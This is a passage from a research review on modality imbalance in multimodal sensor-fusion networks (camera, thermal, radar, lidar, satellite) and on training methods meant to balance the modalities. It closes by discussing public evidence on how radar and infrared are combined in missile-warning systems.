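| Uncertainty-guided | 21.69 | 13.36 | 12.23 | 84.67 |
| Causal Mode Multiplexer | 70.44 | 34.96 | 57.09 | 87.80 |

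The first four detectors did very badly on ROTX-MP. After training on KAIST, Halfway Fusion did best of the four on ROTX-MP, although it was the least accurate on ordinary KAIST images.

Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar scenes rather than heat, since ROTX-MP shows eight volunteers at distances of up to 15 metres and the detector was trained on street images. The Causal Mode Multiplexer partly controls for this because it builds on the uncertainty-guided detector and is trained on the same images. After training on FLIR, it scored 57.09, while the uncertainty-guided detector scored 12.23. The colour images therefore contained enough information to find many of the people, but ordinary training had not led the detector to use it.

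The method calculates one score from colour, one from thermal and one from the fused features. If the two single-camera scores agree on whether a pedestrian is present, the network combines all three scores as usual. If they disagree, it estimates what the thermal image contributes by itself, using neutral values for everything else, and subtracts that contribution. Kim and colleagues also tried making the subtraction for every test image after ordinary training on KAIST. This raised the ROTX-MP score to 57.05, but the miss rate on ordinary KAIST images rose from 8.67% to 27.27%. (The miss rate is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several sensitivity settings.)

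On KAIST, the uncertainty-guided detector had a miss rate of 5.05% at night, when the colour camera contributes little, and 10.11% by day. Heat was therefore nearly sufficient for a detection, as well as nearly necessary. A rule that required both cameras to detect a person would also miss people behind glass, but it would not report a person on heat alone.

*MSCoTDet* (2024), by some of the same researchers, repeats the diagnosis but tries a different remedy. It adds scores from a language model that reasons about the physical evidence in each image.

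### Taking away one camera

Later studies measured reliance by removing one camera's image. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, tested a plain two-camera detector on KAIST. Its miss rate was 15.5% with both images, 23.6% with thermal alone and 64.6% with colour alone. Darkness does not explain the gap between the two cameras, because the miss rate on daytime images was still 29.8% with thermal alone and 53.5% with colour alone.

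Part of the imbalance probably reflects a real difference in how much information the two cameras provide. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces another driving dataset, reports that infrared-only detectors generally beat colour-only ones. The table below therefore compares a fused detector with single-camera networks. The middle three columns show results for a fused detector called DAMS-DETR, from *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). The last two show results for networks trained on one camera's images alone, from *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB-Infrared Perception* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The scores are a stricter form of average precision that also rewards locating each object exactly.

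| Dataset | Fused detector, both images | Fused detector, infrared only | Fused detector, visible only | Infrared network | Visible network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP (pedestrians in low light) | 69.6 | 69.3 | 15.0 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| FLIR (people, cars, bicycles) | 49.3 | 47.0 | 28.4 | 38.3 | 28.2 |
| M3FD (six kinds of road object) | 52.9 | 26.9 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

The single-camera networks differ in design from the fused detector, so only large gaps in their scores mean much. On FLIR, the fused detector did about as well with visible images as a network trained on them, so its preference for infrared may simply reflect better data. On LLVIP, it left most of the visible information unused, scoring 15.0 with visible images, compared with 53.6 for a network trained on them. It still lost almost no accuracy overall, because infrared was nearly enough by itself. This is the redundant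 case, in which overall accuracy doesn't reveal that the model neglects a sensor. ICAFusion, another fused detector that Yang and colleagues tested, scored 63.4 on LLVIP with infrared alone and 1.0 with visible images alone.

The result on M3FD is more surprising, because the two cameras were equally useful on average but the fused detector depended much more on visible light. Yang and colleagues point to objects such as traffic lights, which are easier to recognise in visible light. *Representation Space Constrained Learning with Modality Decoupling for Multimodal Object Detection* (Shao and Shi, 2025) gives scores by category that partly support this. With one standard detector, visible images were better for lamps (82.9 against 70.5) and infrared images were better for people (81.3 against 72.2). A network that used both cameras well would rely on different cameras for different objects.

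Liu and colleagues also found that visible light dominated on M3FD. Accuracy fell when they multiplied the visible-light encoder's gradients by three, and fell further when they multiplied them by five. Their Modality Dominance Index combines the entropy of each encoder's features, which is higher when activity is spread evenly, with the sensitivity of a detection loss to those features. The index describes how training treats each camera, which is not quite the same as how much the finished detector depends on that camera. Noise can also raise the entropy by spreading activity across features without making them useful.

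Shao and Shi observe that fused detectors miss some objects that single-camera detectors find. They explain this with a version of the shared-error analysis, in which the camera that is harder to learn from receives the weaker training signal. They also argue that fused detectors receive larger errors than single-camera ones on background areas, but this assumes that the second camera always raises the score. Its features are roughly non-negative, but their weights can be negative, and a trained network should use negative weights to lower the score on background areas.

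Scores with one sensor removed also depend on what the tester substitutes for the missing input. On FLIR, Yang and colleagues gave CFT only infrared for half of the test scenes and only visible light for the other half, and it scored 58.6 on the ordinary measure of average precision. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) reports 35.0 for the same detector in what seems to be the same situation, although both papers report 78.7 with complete pairs. The direction of a large imbalance is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

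### Radar and lidar with cameras

Ordinary car radar produces sparse points with little height information. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024), a survey, notes that camera-only detectors significantly outperform radar-only ones, so the leading fused systems start from a camera detector and add radar data at various stages. This design favours the camera before training begins. In *RaCFormer* (2024), the fused network's average precision for cars was 52.8 without radar and 27.2 without the cameras. CRN, an older network, scored 43.8 without radar and 12.8 without the cameras.

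Radar still mattered despite the camera's dominance. *RCBEVDet++* (2024) reports that three kinds of radar failure lowered CRN's score by 4.5, 11.8 and 25.0 points. The same failures lowered the score of RCBEVDet, which uses attention to align the two sensors' features, by 0.9, 6.4 and 10.4 points.

Newer "4D" radar also measures height, which can make it the stronger sensor. *CVFusion* (2025) found that a network using 4D radar alone was much more accurate than one using the camera alone, and that simple fusion greatly improved on both. *ZFusion* (2025) found that fusing 4D radar and camera by convolution made poor use of the camera, while an attention-based design used the two sensors more evenly. This finding comes from inspecting the fused features, which is weaker evidence than a removal test.

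When a camera is paired with lidar, which measures distance by laser, the camera usually has less influence. *MambaFusion* (2026) kept 85.2% of its average precision without cameras and 67.3% without lidar, even though it was trained with sensors randomly missing. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also found that blocking the lidar did far more harm than blocking the cameras. Much of this reliance on lidar is reasonable, since the task is to locate objects in three dimensions and lidar measures their position directly.

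Some models depend on one sensor by design. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes networks that use lidar to propose where objects might be and treat the images as auxiliary information. If the lidar misses an object, the network may be unable to recover it from the images. A warning model that used infrared detections to decide which radar data to examine would depend on infrared in a similar way, regardless of what it learned in training.

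### Radar and optical satellite images

Hafner, Ban and Nascetti (2023) applied Wu and colleagues' conditional utilization rate to satellite data in *Investigating Imbalances Between SAR and Optical Utilization for Multi-Modal Urban Mapping*. Their network mapped built-up areas from optical images and synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes. It had one branch per sensor and four modules that passed information between the branches.

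Over five training runs, the utilization of radar given optical data averaged 0.37, and that of optical data given radar averaged 0.17. The network therefore relied more on radar, although the average difference of 0.20 had a standard deviation of 0.14. The optical branch was more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.673 compared with 0.613 for the radar branch (F1 penalises both missed areas and false ones), but it owed much of its accuracy to information from radar. Comparing the branches' accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the network relied more on optical data.

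The published figures allow a rough check on how well each encoder had learned. Cutting the connection would reduce the optical branch's score to about 0.673 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.42 and the radar branch's to about 0.613 × (1 − 0.17) = 0.51. In an earlier study, networks trained on one sensor alone scored 0.580 with optical data and 0.574 with radar. Both branches fell below these scores, the optical one by more than twice as much. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, which replaces the missing information with an average from the training sites. Those sites were in the United States, Canada and Australia, while the test sites were spread around the world.

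Hafner and colleagues suggest that the network learned radar faster because buildings produce strong, simple echoes but look very varied in optical images. *Now We Know?* (2026) tested TerraMind and THOR, two large models for satellite data, in a comparison that included flood mapping. Radar had no such advantage there, although water also has a simple radar signature, a weak echo. TerraMind's best score was 0.910 with optical images alone, 0.896 with both sensors and 0.825 with radar alone. The paper calls optical data dominant because of its better performance, but did not measure which sensor the fused model relied on. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and only the urban mapping result is direct evidence of reliance.

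### Colour and depth

In their defect-detection study, Long and colleagues ran the blurring experiments described in the previous section and also tracked when one sensor began to suppress the other. They used Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to an encoder's weights would alter the network's outputs. They estimated it by averaging the squared size of each encoder's gradient over the examples. If an encoder had two weights, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 on one example, the squared size for that example would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

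Long and colleagues tracked how much information the colour and depth encoders held during training in three networks. When the networks were trained on colour alone or depth alone, the amounts were similar and changed in similar ways. In joint training, one sensor's encoder gained much more information than the other's early on, even though the suppressed sensor had performed well alone. In EasyNet, the suppressed sensor seems to have been depth, because the information in its encoder increased when the researchers corrected the imbalance. But in Wu and colleagues' gesture network, depth dominated colour.

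The pattern fits the shared-error analysis, but it does not show how much the finished network relies on each sensor. The estimate uses gradients of the training loss, so a low value for depth may only mean that the network has already removed most of the error using colour. Correcting the imbalance raised the average detection score of four networks by 0.6 to 1.9 points on MVTec 3D-AD, a dataset of manufactured and natural objects. The suppression that the method could undo had therefore reduced accuracy only slightly.

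### Networks that use both sensors

Combining sensors often works well. *RaLiFlow* (2025) uses radar and lidar, which each supply information the other lacks, to estimate how points in a traffic scene move. Using both sensors improved its overall result by 16.5% over lidar alone and 30.8% over radar alone.

Other networks stay accurate when either sensor's data is degraded or missing. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a drone detector that adjusts how much weight it gives each camera. On the last of its four accuracy measures, apparently the strictest, it scored 88.0 with normal images, 87.0 with degraded visible images and 82.7 with degraded infrared images. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) reports good results from radar or camera alone, whereas a rival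 design did poorly with only radar.

This is what engineers want for a self-driving car, but it is a drawback for two-sensor confirmation, since such a model might raise an alarm on either sensor alone. Tian and colleagues' results on FLIR show how easily ordinary tests with complete data can miss the difference. Their plain detector scored 75.5 with both cameras, 43.3 with thermal alone and 40.1 with colour alone, so it needed both. Their improved detector scored 78.8 with both, but still 75.2 with thermal alone. The plain detector had not necessarily learned to require confirmation, however, since it had also never been trained with an image missing.

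*When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026), an aerial survey of red deer, ran separate detectors on colour and thermal video, then matched the resulting tracks. On four flights with 26 detectable animals, the detectors produced 94 tracks. Of the 34 that had no match from the other sensor, 33 were false and one was a real deer that the thermal detector never found. Requiring both sensors to detect an animal would have removed the 33 false tracks but would also have missed that deer.

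Differences between datasets are the best-supported explanation for why the dominant sensor varies, since DAMS-DETR relied on infrared in the LLVIP dataset and on visible light in M3FD. Pretraining probably matters too. *SAMSOD* (2025) adapted a model pretrained on colour photographs to paired colour and thermal images, and the colour encoder's larger gradients suggested that it dominated training. *Thermo-VL* (2026) added thermal images to a vision-language model pretrained on colour images, and hid blocks of the colour image during training to discourage over-reliance on it. But DAMS-DETR also started from weights trained on colour photographs, and still came to depend on infrared in LLVIP.

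There is less evidence on fusion depth. *Now We Know?* suggests that its two models gained nothing from radar because they combined the sensors too simply, by joining the inputs or averaging the features, but this is a conjecture.

Yang and colleagues trained a detector on complete FLIR pairs, and it scored 18.5 with visible images alone. When they split 60% of the training pairs into separate single-camera examples, that score rose to 37.5, while the score with both cameras hardly changed (49.9 and 50.1).

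### How close these pairs are to missile warning

The most worrying similarity to missile warning is in the pedestrian datasets, where people are visible to both cameras by day and mainly to the thermal camera at night, but never to the colour camera alone. Recordings of missile launches would probably have a similar gap. The satellites detect a missile before the radars do, so some moments would have infrared evidence alone and others would have evidence from both sensors, but few would show a real missile that only the radars had detected. If engineers labelled each recording "attack" from liftoff onwards, training would reward the model for deciding on infrared alone during the first minutes. Labelling it an attack only once both sensors had detected the missile would remove that reward.

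The paired-camera studies resemble missile warning less closely in timing. The cameras photograph the same scene at nearly the same moment, and the benchmarks mostly align their images. A warning model might have to match an infrared plume to a later radar track. Training would then favor comparing the sensors, unless the model could already identify the attack from the plume.

The driving results give little guidance on which sensor would dominate in missile warning, which is hard to predict because neither would have the advantage in detail that cameras have over ordinary car radar. A FLIR image has 640 × 512 pixels, enough to show the shape of a person or a car. In an image from a distant satellite, a missile plume is more likely to be a small bright spot. A radar track is a short series of positions and speeds.

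Attacks are also far rarer than pedestrians. The KAIST miss rate averages over settings that allow between one false detection per 100 images and one per image. Even at the strictest setting, a warning system that made one judgement a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day. A detector that does well on KAIST may be useless at the false-alarm rates that missile warning requires.

The camera datasets are small by current standards, with 12,025 training pairs in LLVIP, 7,601 in KAIST, 4,129 in the aligned version of FLIR and 3,368 in M3FD. A missile-warning model could train on many more simulated examples, but if every simulated attack had a visible plume, the extra data would not remove the bias that Kim and colleagues found.

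## Trials of training methods that aim for balance

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to stop one modality from dominating. These rebalancing methods raise accuracy substantially on some datasets, but the gains vary widely between studies, and researchers seldom test whether the trained network needs both inputs to reach a decision.

One widely used approach changes the size of the gradients. On-the-fly gradient modulation, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares how much each modality contributes to the score of the correct answer and shrinks the gradients of the encoder whose modality contributes more. Its full version, OGM-GE, also adds random noise to help the network generalize.

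Other methods, such as Gradient-Blending, give each modality its own loss. Multi-objective methods adjust at each step how these losses combine with the loss on the fused output. Random removal hides a modality in some training examples, so that the network has to predict from the other. Separate pretraining trains each encoder alone before joint training. Many recent methods combine several of these ideas.

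### A gradient method step by step

*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* enlarges the weaker encoder's gradients instead of shrinking the stronger one's. It identifies the weaker encoder by attaching a one-layer classifier, called a probe, to each encoder. The probes learn from the encoders' features, but training them does not change the encoders because no gradients pass back from the probes.

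Suppose that a network receives sound and video, and that the probes' running average accuracies are 0.80 for sound and 0.50 for video. Every 20 training steps, the method does the following:

1. It trains the probes on half of the current batch of examples and tests them on the other half. Say that sound scores 0.90 and video 0.40.
2. It updates each running average to 0.1 × the new result + 0.9 × the old average, which gives 0.81 for sound and 0.49 for video. The utilization gap is the highest average minus the lowest, here 0.32.
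3. It gives each modality a weakness score, equal to its distance from the best modality divided by the gap. Sound gets 0 and video gets 1.
4. It sets a target multiplier of 1 + 0.75 × weakness, which is 1 for sound and 1.75 for video.
5. It moves the current multiplier, which starts at 1, part of the way to the target. For video the result is 0.3 × 1.75 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.225.
6. It multiplies the video encoder's gradients by 1.225 until the next check.

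If the next check gives the same target, the multiplier rises to 1.38, and it eventually approaches 1.75. The most successful version also uses OGM-GE. If OGM-GE multiplied the sound gradients by 0.6, the ratio of video gradients to sound gradients would roughly double.

According to the paper, the boost fades as the modalities approach balance, but with two modalities it barely fades. The formula divides by the gap, so the weaker modality's score is almost exactly 1 whether the gap is 0.32 or 0.01. The boost disappears only when the gap is about the size of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

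The optimizer can also cancel much of the boost. Under plain gradient descent, an average multiplier of 1.64 made the video encoder's weight changes 1.50 times as large. Under Adam, a common optimizer that rescales updates according to their recent size, a multiplier of 1.48 made them only 1.17 times as large.

### How the utilization gap varies

The table shows the gap after ordinary joint training. Each dataset had five runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples.

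| Dataset | Inputs | Average gap | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions) | Sound, video | 0.268 | 0.241–0.307 |
| CMU-MOSI (sentiment) | Text, sound, video | 0.222 | 0.178–0.273 |
| CH-SIMS (sentiment) | Text, sound, video | 0.178 | 0.112–0.322 |
| Twitter15 (sentiment) | Text, images | 0.150 | 0.019–0.260 |
| Sarcasm | Text, images | 0.076 | 0.068–0.086 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | Sound, video | 0.038 | 0.022–0.055 |
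| AVE (everyday events) | Sound, video | 0.017 | 0.005–0.027 |

The paper counts a gap above 0.15 as high imbalance. CH-SIMS and Twitter15 each exceeded that level with three seeds and fell below it with at least one, so a single training run could put either dataset in either group. The gap also changes during training. On CREMA-D it averaged 0.473 after 25 passes through the data and 0.268 after 100.

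A more serious problem is that the probes are tested on training examples. In one CREMA-D run with the boost and OGM-GE, the final gap was 0.308, compared with 0.245 after ordinary training from the same seed, so the method had made the imbalance worse by its own measure. But when new probes were fitted after training and apparently scored on held-out clips, the average gap was only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 12.5 after ordinary training.

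Memorisation probably explains the contradiction. The sound probe was 94.6% accurate on training clips, while the later sound probes averaged 57.9%. A large gap during training may therefore mean that one encoder has memorised more rather than learned more.

### Results on three common datasets

The table shows the percentage accuracy of the fused output, first with ordinary joint training and then with each method. The rows come from studies with different set-ups, so only the change within a cell is meaningful.

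| Method | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled gradient learning | 65.1 → 77.5 | 64.5 → 74.8 | 47.9 → 52.5 |
| Multi-objective sensor learning | 60.3 → 76.0 | 59.8 → 69.6 | 60.8 → 69.1 |
| Unbiased dynamic fusion | 58.8 → 70.0 | 65.0 → 70.0 | – |
| GeoBalance, frozen encoders | 65.5 → 77.7 | 65.4 → 72.3 | 47.8 → 49.9 |
| Probe-guided boost with OGM-GE | 61.6 → 71.5 | 79.1 → 77.3 | – |

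In *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) use the fused loss to adjust only the fusion layers and the final classifier, not the encoders. To train the sound encoder, they set the video features to zero, pass the sound features through the usual fusion layers, and use the resulting loss. They train the video encoder in the same way.

On all three datasets, both encoders were more accurate than encoders trained alone. On CREMA-D, the video encoder reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 68.2% when trained alone and 36.7% after ordinary joint training.

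Wei and colleagues argue that joint training weakens the signal to every encoder, including the dominant one. Their proof assumes that the other modality already favours the correct answer. When it favours a wrong answer, the joint error is larger than the single-modality error, so the encoder receives a stronger signal. The remedy also prevents encoders from receiving an error from the combined prediction, so they are not trained to learn features that are useful only in combination. A warning model might need such features to check whether a radar track and an infrared plume belong to the same missile.

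The multi-objective method of Fernando and colleagues adds only the most neglected modality's loss. It scored 69.6% on Kinetics-Sounds, compared with 60.7% for adding all the separate losses with equal weight. It also did much better than equal weighting on CREMA-D, where equal weighting reached 65.5%. An older multi-objective method, MMPareto, reached 68.6% on Kinetics-Sounds, a difference within the variation between runs, but the new method's balancing step was about 20 times faster than MMPareto's on VGGSound. On UR-Funny, a humor dataset with text, sound and video, the new method scored 64.5%, compared with 63.1% for ordinary joint training and 63.7% for text alone.

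Shen, Chen and Zhang (*AIM*, 2025) adjust the training within each encoder because some layers and weights learn more slowly than others. They divide each encoder into four blocks and use a small auxiliary network to find poorly trained weights in each block. They put these weights into an extra copy of the block and train the copies alongside the originals. The adjustment is stronger at depths where the modalities differ more. On Kinetics-Sounds, the sound encoder's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.2% and the video encoder's from 30.4% to 37.3%. The encoders reached 60.4% and 37.8%, respectively, when trained alone.

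*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* adjusts the finished model's modality weights for each example. It estimates how noisy each input is, and measures the model's dependence on a modality by how much the output scores change when that modality is removed. On CREMA-D, the dependence was 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for video, where 1 means equal dependence. The method then divides each modality's weight by the model's dependence on it. With clean inputs, sound gets a weight of 0.2 and video 0.8, so weight times dependence is 0.32 for both. The method therefore aims for equal influence whenever the inputs are equally clean, even if one is more informative.

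The method was 67.5% accurate on CREMA-D when moderate random noise affected half of the inputs, compared with 60.3% for the best competing method. Without the correction for dependence, its accuracy was 64.1%.

*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing* reports a smaller trial of random removal. It retested the part of *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* that sometimes drops the dominant modality's features during training. On CREMA-D, with a simple fusion layer, dropping features raised accuracy from 59.2% to 65.4%. Gradient modulation alone reached 63.7%, and the two together reached 69.8%.

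### GeoBalance and separate pretraining

Larger gradients may not help an encoder whose features have already deteriorated. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBalance*, monitor two properties of the weaker modality's features. One is how well the features separate the possible answers. The other is the effective number of directions in which features vary among examples with the same answer:

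effective directions = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances).

If two directions each have a variance of 5, the result is 100 ÷ 50 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is 100 ÷ 82, or about 1.2, because nearly all of the variation lies in one direction. When both properties fall below 70% of their early values, GeoBalance adds losses that push the features for different answers apart and spread them over more directions.

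Applying these losses throughout training, instead of only after detecting a deterioration, lowered accuracy on CREMA-D from 87.3% to 70.9%.

The evidence that ordinary training causes this deterioration is weaker. Xiong and colleagues define "collapse" as a fall in both properties, but in their plot for ordinary training on CREMA-D, the number of directions fell while the separation between answers improved slightly.

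In the same trial, starting GeoBalance from encoders pretrained separately on one modality each, instead of from random weights, raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 83.3% to 87.3% and on the other five datasets by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The comparison does not include ordinary joint training from the same pretrained encoders with all their weights free to change, so it is unclear how much GeoBalance itself adds to the final accuracy.

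### Why the gains are hard to compare

Studies that use the same dataset often start from very different networks. These are the accuracies of the two encoders on CREMA-D after ordinary joint training, in percent:

| Study | Sound encoder | Video encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando and colleagues | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Wei and colleagues | 59.6 | 36.7 |
| *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* | 58.7 | 46.1 |
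| Shen and colleagues | 58.7 | 66.6 |

The sound encoder performs about equally well in every study, but the video encoder's performance ranges from near chance to better than the sound encoder's. Differences in the number of video frames, the starting weights and how the encoders were tested may all contribute. A method meant to correct neglect of video has far more room to improve the video encoder in the first study than in the last.

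The same method can therefore look excellent or harmful, depending on the trial. OGM-GE raised accuracy on CREMA-D by 14.2 points in the trial by Fernando and colleagues and by 3.7 points in the one by Wei and colleagues. Adaptive gradient modulation, a related method, lowered accuracy by 13.6 points in the first trial and raised it by 4.5 in the second.

Comparisons under matched conditions are more informative. Xiong and colleagues compared methods using the data splits and network designs of BalanceBenchmark, in which Xu and colleagues had compared 17 methods. With frozen encoders, average accuracy over six datasets was 75.8% for GeoBalance, 74.8% for Gradient-Blending, which was published in 2020, and 71.7% for ordinary joint training. Gradient-Blending was more accurate than GeoBalance on four of the six datasets.

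*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing* also reran competing methods under matched conditions, with less favourable results. It compared four established methods with ordinary joint training on six classification datasets other than CREMA-D. Only one of the 24 comparisons showed a gain of more than one point, and five showed a loss of more than one point. The researchers kept each method's published settings, so retuning might have improved the results. They also reported each network's results from the point in training where its test accuracy was highest, which inflates the scores of every method, including ordinary joint training.

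The probe-guided boost did little by itself, changing scores by between −0.6 and +1.1 points on eight datasets. Adding it to OGM-GE on CREMA-D gave a further 2.3 points over five seeds. With 15 seeds, the estimate fell to 1.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.6), and results for single seeds ranged from −1.9 to +6.5. The researchers calculated that five runs of each version would detect an effect of about this size only 38% of the time. Many published gains of one or two points are based on five or fewer runs.

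The encoders' starting weights can change whether a method helps or hurts accuracy. On AVE, the boost with OGM-GE raised accuracy by 0.7 points when the encoders had been pretrained on photographs but lowered it by 4.6 points when they started from random weights.

### Does better balance bring better accuracy?

On CREMA-D, the better-balanced networks in the probe-guided trial were usually more accurate. Ranking eight training methods by smallest gap between their encoders after training gives nearly the same order as ranking them by highest fused accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The gap ranged from 2.3 points for the boost with OGM-GE, which was the most accurate method at 71.5%, to 37.6 points for adaptive gradient modulation, which was the least accurate at 57.4%.

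This does not show that balance itself improves accuracy. The sound encoders in these networks were all between 55% and 61% accurate, so the gap depended mostly on the video encoder's accuracy. A better video encoder should improve the network's accuracy whether or not it matches the sound encoder.

The results of Fernando and colleagues on the same dataset separate the two better:

| Training | Sound | Video | Fused output |
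|---|---|---|---|
| Separate losses with equal weight | 58.8 | 59.7 | 65.5 |
| OGM-GE | 53.8 | 47.8 | 74.5 |
| Multi-objective sensor learning | 55.6 | 59.8 | 76.0 |

Equal weighting produced the best-balanced encoders, and neither was much worse than its counterpart in the other two networks, but the fused output was 9 to 10 points less accurate than theirs. OGM-GE's fused output was far more accurate, although its encoders were weaker and less balanced. A fused network's accuracy depends partly on how well the encoders' features work together, which testing each encoder separately does not measure.

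### The case for unequal use

If one modality is more informative, an accurate model should usually rely on it more. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors, typically 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The best weighted average gives the first sensor a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and has a typical error of 0.95. Equal weights give a typical error of 1.58, which is worse than using the first sensor alone.

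Xiong and colleagues take a similar view. GeoBalance is meant to keep the weaker modality good enough to contribute when it has useful information, not to equalise the modalities. They cite other 2026 research in which favouring the better-performing modality sometimes helped.

The sentiment datasets give this view some support. In the probe-guided trial, text alone was already nearly sufficient on CH-SIMS and CMU-MOSI, and making the boost six times stronger did not clearly change accuracy on either. The gap between the strongest and weakest encoders on CMU-MOSI went from 22.1 to 22.5 points. The other modalities may have contained little more useful information, although the optimizer used for these networks, Adam, also cancelled much of the boost. The method does not distinguish a neglected modality from an uninformative one, so it would amplify even pure noise.

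In missile warning, radar could be less informative than infrared on average and still be essential for confirmation.

### An audit of gradient conflict

Some methods look for conflict between training objectives. Two objectives conflict when their gradients point in partly opposite directions, so a training step that improves one worsens the other. GeoBalance removes the part of the joint gradient that conflicts with its corrective losses. Without this removal, its accuracy on CREMA-D fell from 87.3% to 79.1%.

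*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient conflict predicts how well a trained network performs. The networks had two tasks rather than two competing input modalities. One was to answer questions about a 5 × 5 grid of colours, and the other was to generate a grid from a description. Both tasks shared all of the network's weights.

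The researchers trained 63 small networks, using seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of data and three seeds. Conflict between gradients early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final average score on the two tasks, and the confidence interval included zero. In another experiment, removing all the conflict changed the score by 0.002, far less than the variation of 0.037 between seeds.

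That experiment had hardly any gradient conflict to remove. The average before the intervention was 0.005, on a scale where 1 means the gradients are exactly opposed. The result therefore does not show what would happen in a network with strong conflict.

When Jiang and colleagues measured gradient conflict and performance at the same point in training, more conflict went with better scores on three measures of conflict, contrary to the usual assumption. The correlations were 0.32 to 0.37 in size. They describe the signs as inconsistent, but the signs differ only because one measure rises when gradients agree and the other two rise when they conflict. A single method may explain part of this result, because its gradients agreed more than any other method's but its networks answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

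The effective number of directions in the network's features was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70. GeoBalance monitors nearly the same quantity, so the audit gives some support to that part of its design. The final training loss was an even better predictor, with a correlation of −0.93. No one has run a comparable test of the utilization gap across dozens of networks.

### Training a network to manage with one input

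These trials usually measure the accuracy of the fused output and of each encoder, and sometimes each modality's average contribution. None of these measures shows whether a particular decision needed both inputs. A tester could check this by pairing a positive reading from one sensor with a negative reading from the other and counting how often the network still gives a positive answer.

Several of the remedies may make that more likely. Disentangled gradient learning trains each encoder to produce the correct answer while the other modality's features are zero. Random removal trains the whole network to answer from whatever remains. In a warning model, both methods would include training examples in which the model had to answer "attack" from infrared data alone. Engineers could label such examples "unconfirmed" instead, but the network would then learn a different task from the one in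 these trials.

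## Public evidence on radar and infrared fusion for missile warning

None of the networks described so far was built for missile warning. Public documents about warning systems are few and partly redacted. They show that the United States rated its infrared and radar coverage separately in 2011, and that Chinese military researchers have worked on merging data from several sensors into a single assessment. No known public document describes a jointly trained radar-infrared network in service in any country.

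### The US instruction of 2011

US Strategic Command issued its instruction on missile warning in September 2011 and released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research group, in 2018. Hayes, who directs the institute, cautions that a later version may have superseded the instruction and that newer equipment may have replaced much of what it describes. He thinks the main design still holds.

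Under the instruction, the manager of each sensor system rates how much of a defined threat area the system covers. Green means at least 75%, yellow means 25% to 74.9%, and red means less than 25%. The rating for "warning coverage", the ability to detect long-range missile launches with both types of sensor, depends on both the infrared and radar ratings.

Two green ratings do not guarantee that infrared and radar cover the same area. If each covers 75% of an area, the part that both cover could be as small as half. The ratings also describe what the sensors could detect, not how anyone judges a particular event, so both could be green even if a computer merged the two data streams into a single score.

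Launch policy is better evidence that radar and infrared stay separate. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026), current doctrine allows the United States to launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if early-warning satellites and early-warning radars have both detected the attack. A fused score could satisfy that rule only if it came with proof that each sensor type had made its own detection.

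The instruction sets a looser standard for shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in one region. Regional commanders have little time to react, so they accept more false reports to get warnings faster, a policy known as "assured" warning. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release one of these reports, but in a crisis the site commander can reduce that to one.

For regional warning, an area rates green only if two infrared satellites can view all of it from different angles, which helps to locate a missile. Both satellites detect heat, however, so a hot object that resembles a missile could cause a false detection by both.

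Hayes notes that the same satellites and control station serve regional and strategic warning. A fusion model tuned for regional warning would tolerate too many false alarms for strategic use, though the shared equipment would make it tempting to reuse the software.

### The order of detection

Wright and Fetter's timeline shows how far radar detection lags behind infrared. The table gives its times in minutes after launch. The last column is for a fractional orbital weapon, which enters low orbit and comes down on its target before completing one orbit.

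| Event | Ordinary long-range missile | Fractional orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the plume | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report a first level of confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President learns of the threat, if confidence is medium or high | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Radars detect the weapon | 10 | 15 |
| Warhead explodes | 30 | 20 |

The plume lasts only as long as the motors burn. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this at three to five minutes for current long-range missiles. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the missile then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) gives a burn time of about three minutes for US and Russian solid-fuel missiles, and cites Defense Department studies showing that designers could cut that to less than a minute.

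On these figures, the plume disappears about seven minutes before the radars detect anything. A fused model would then never receive both signals at once, so it would have to match each radar track to a stored infrared detection. But the gap depends on geography. Blair, a nuclear security researcher, told the NZ Herald that radars in Alaska would detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes.

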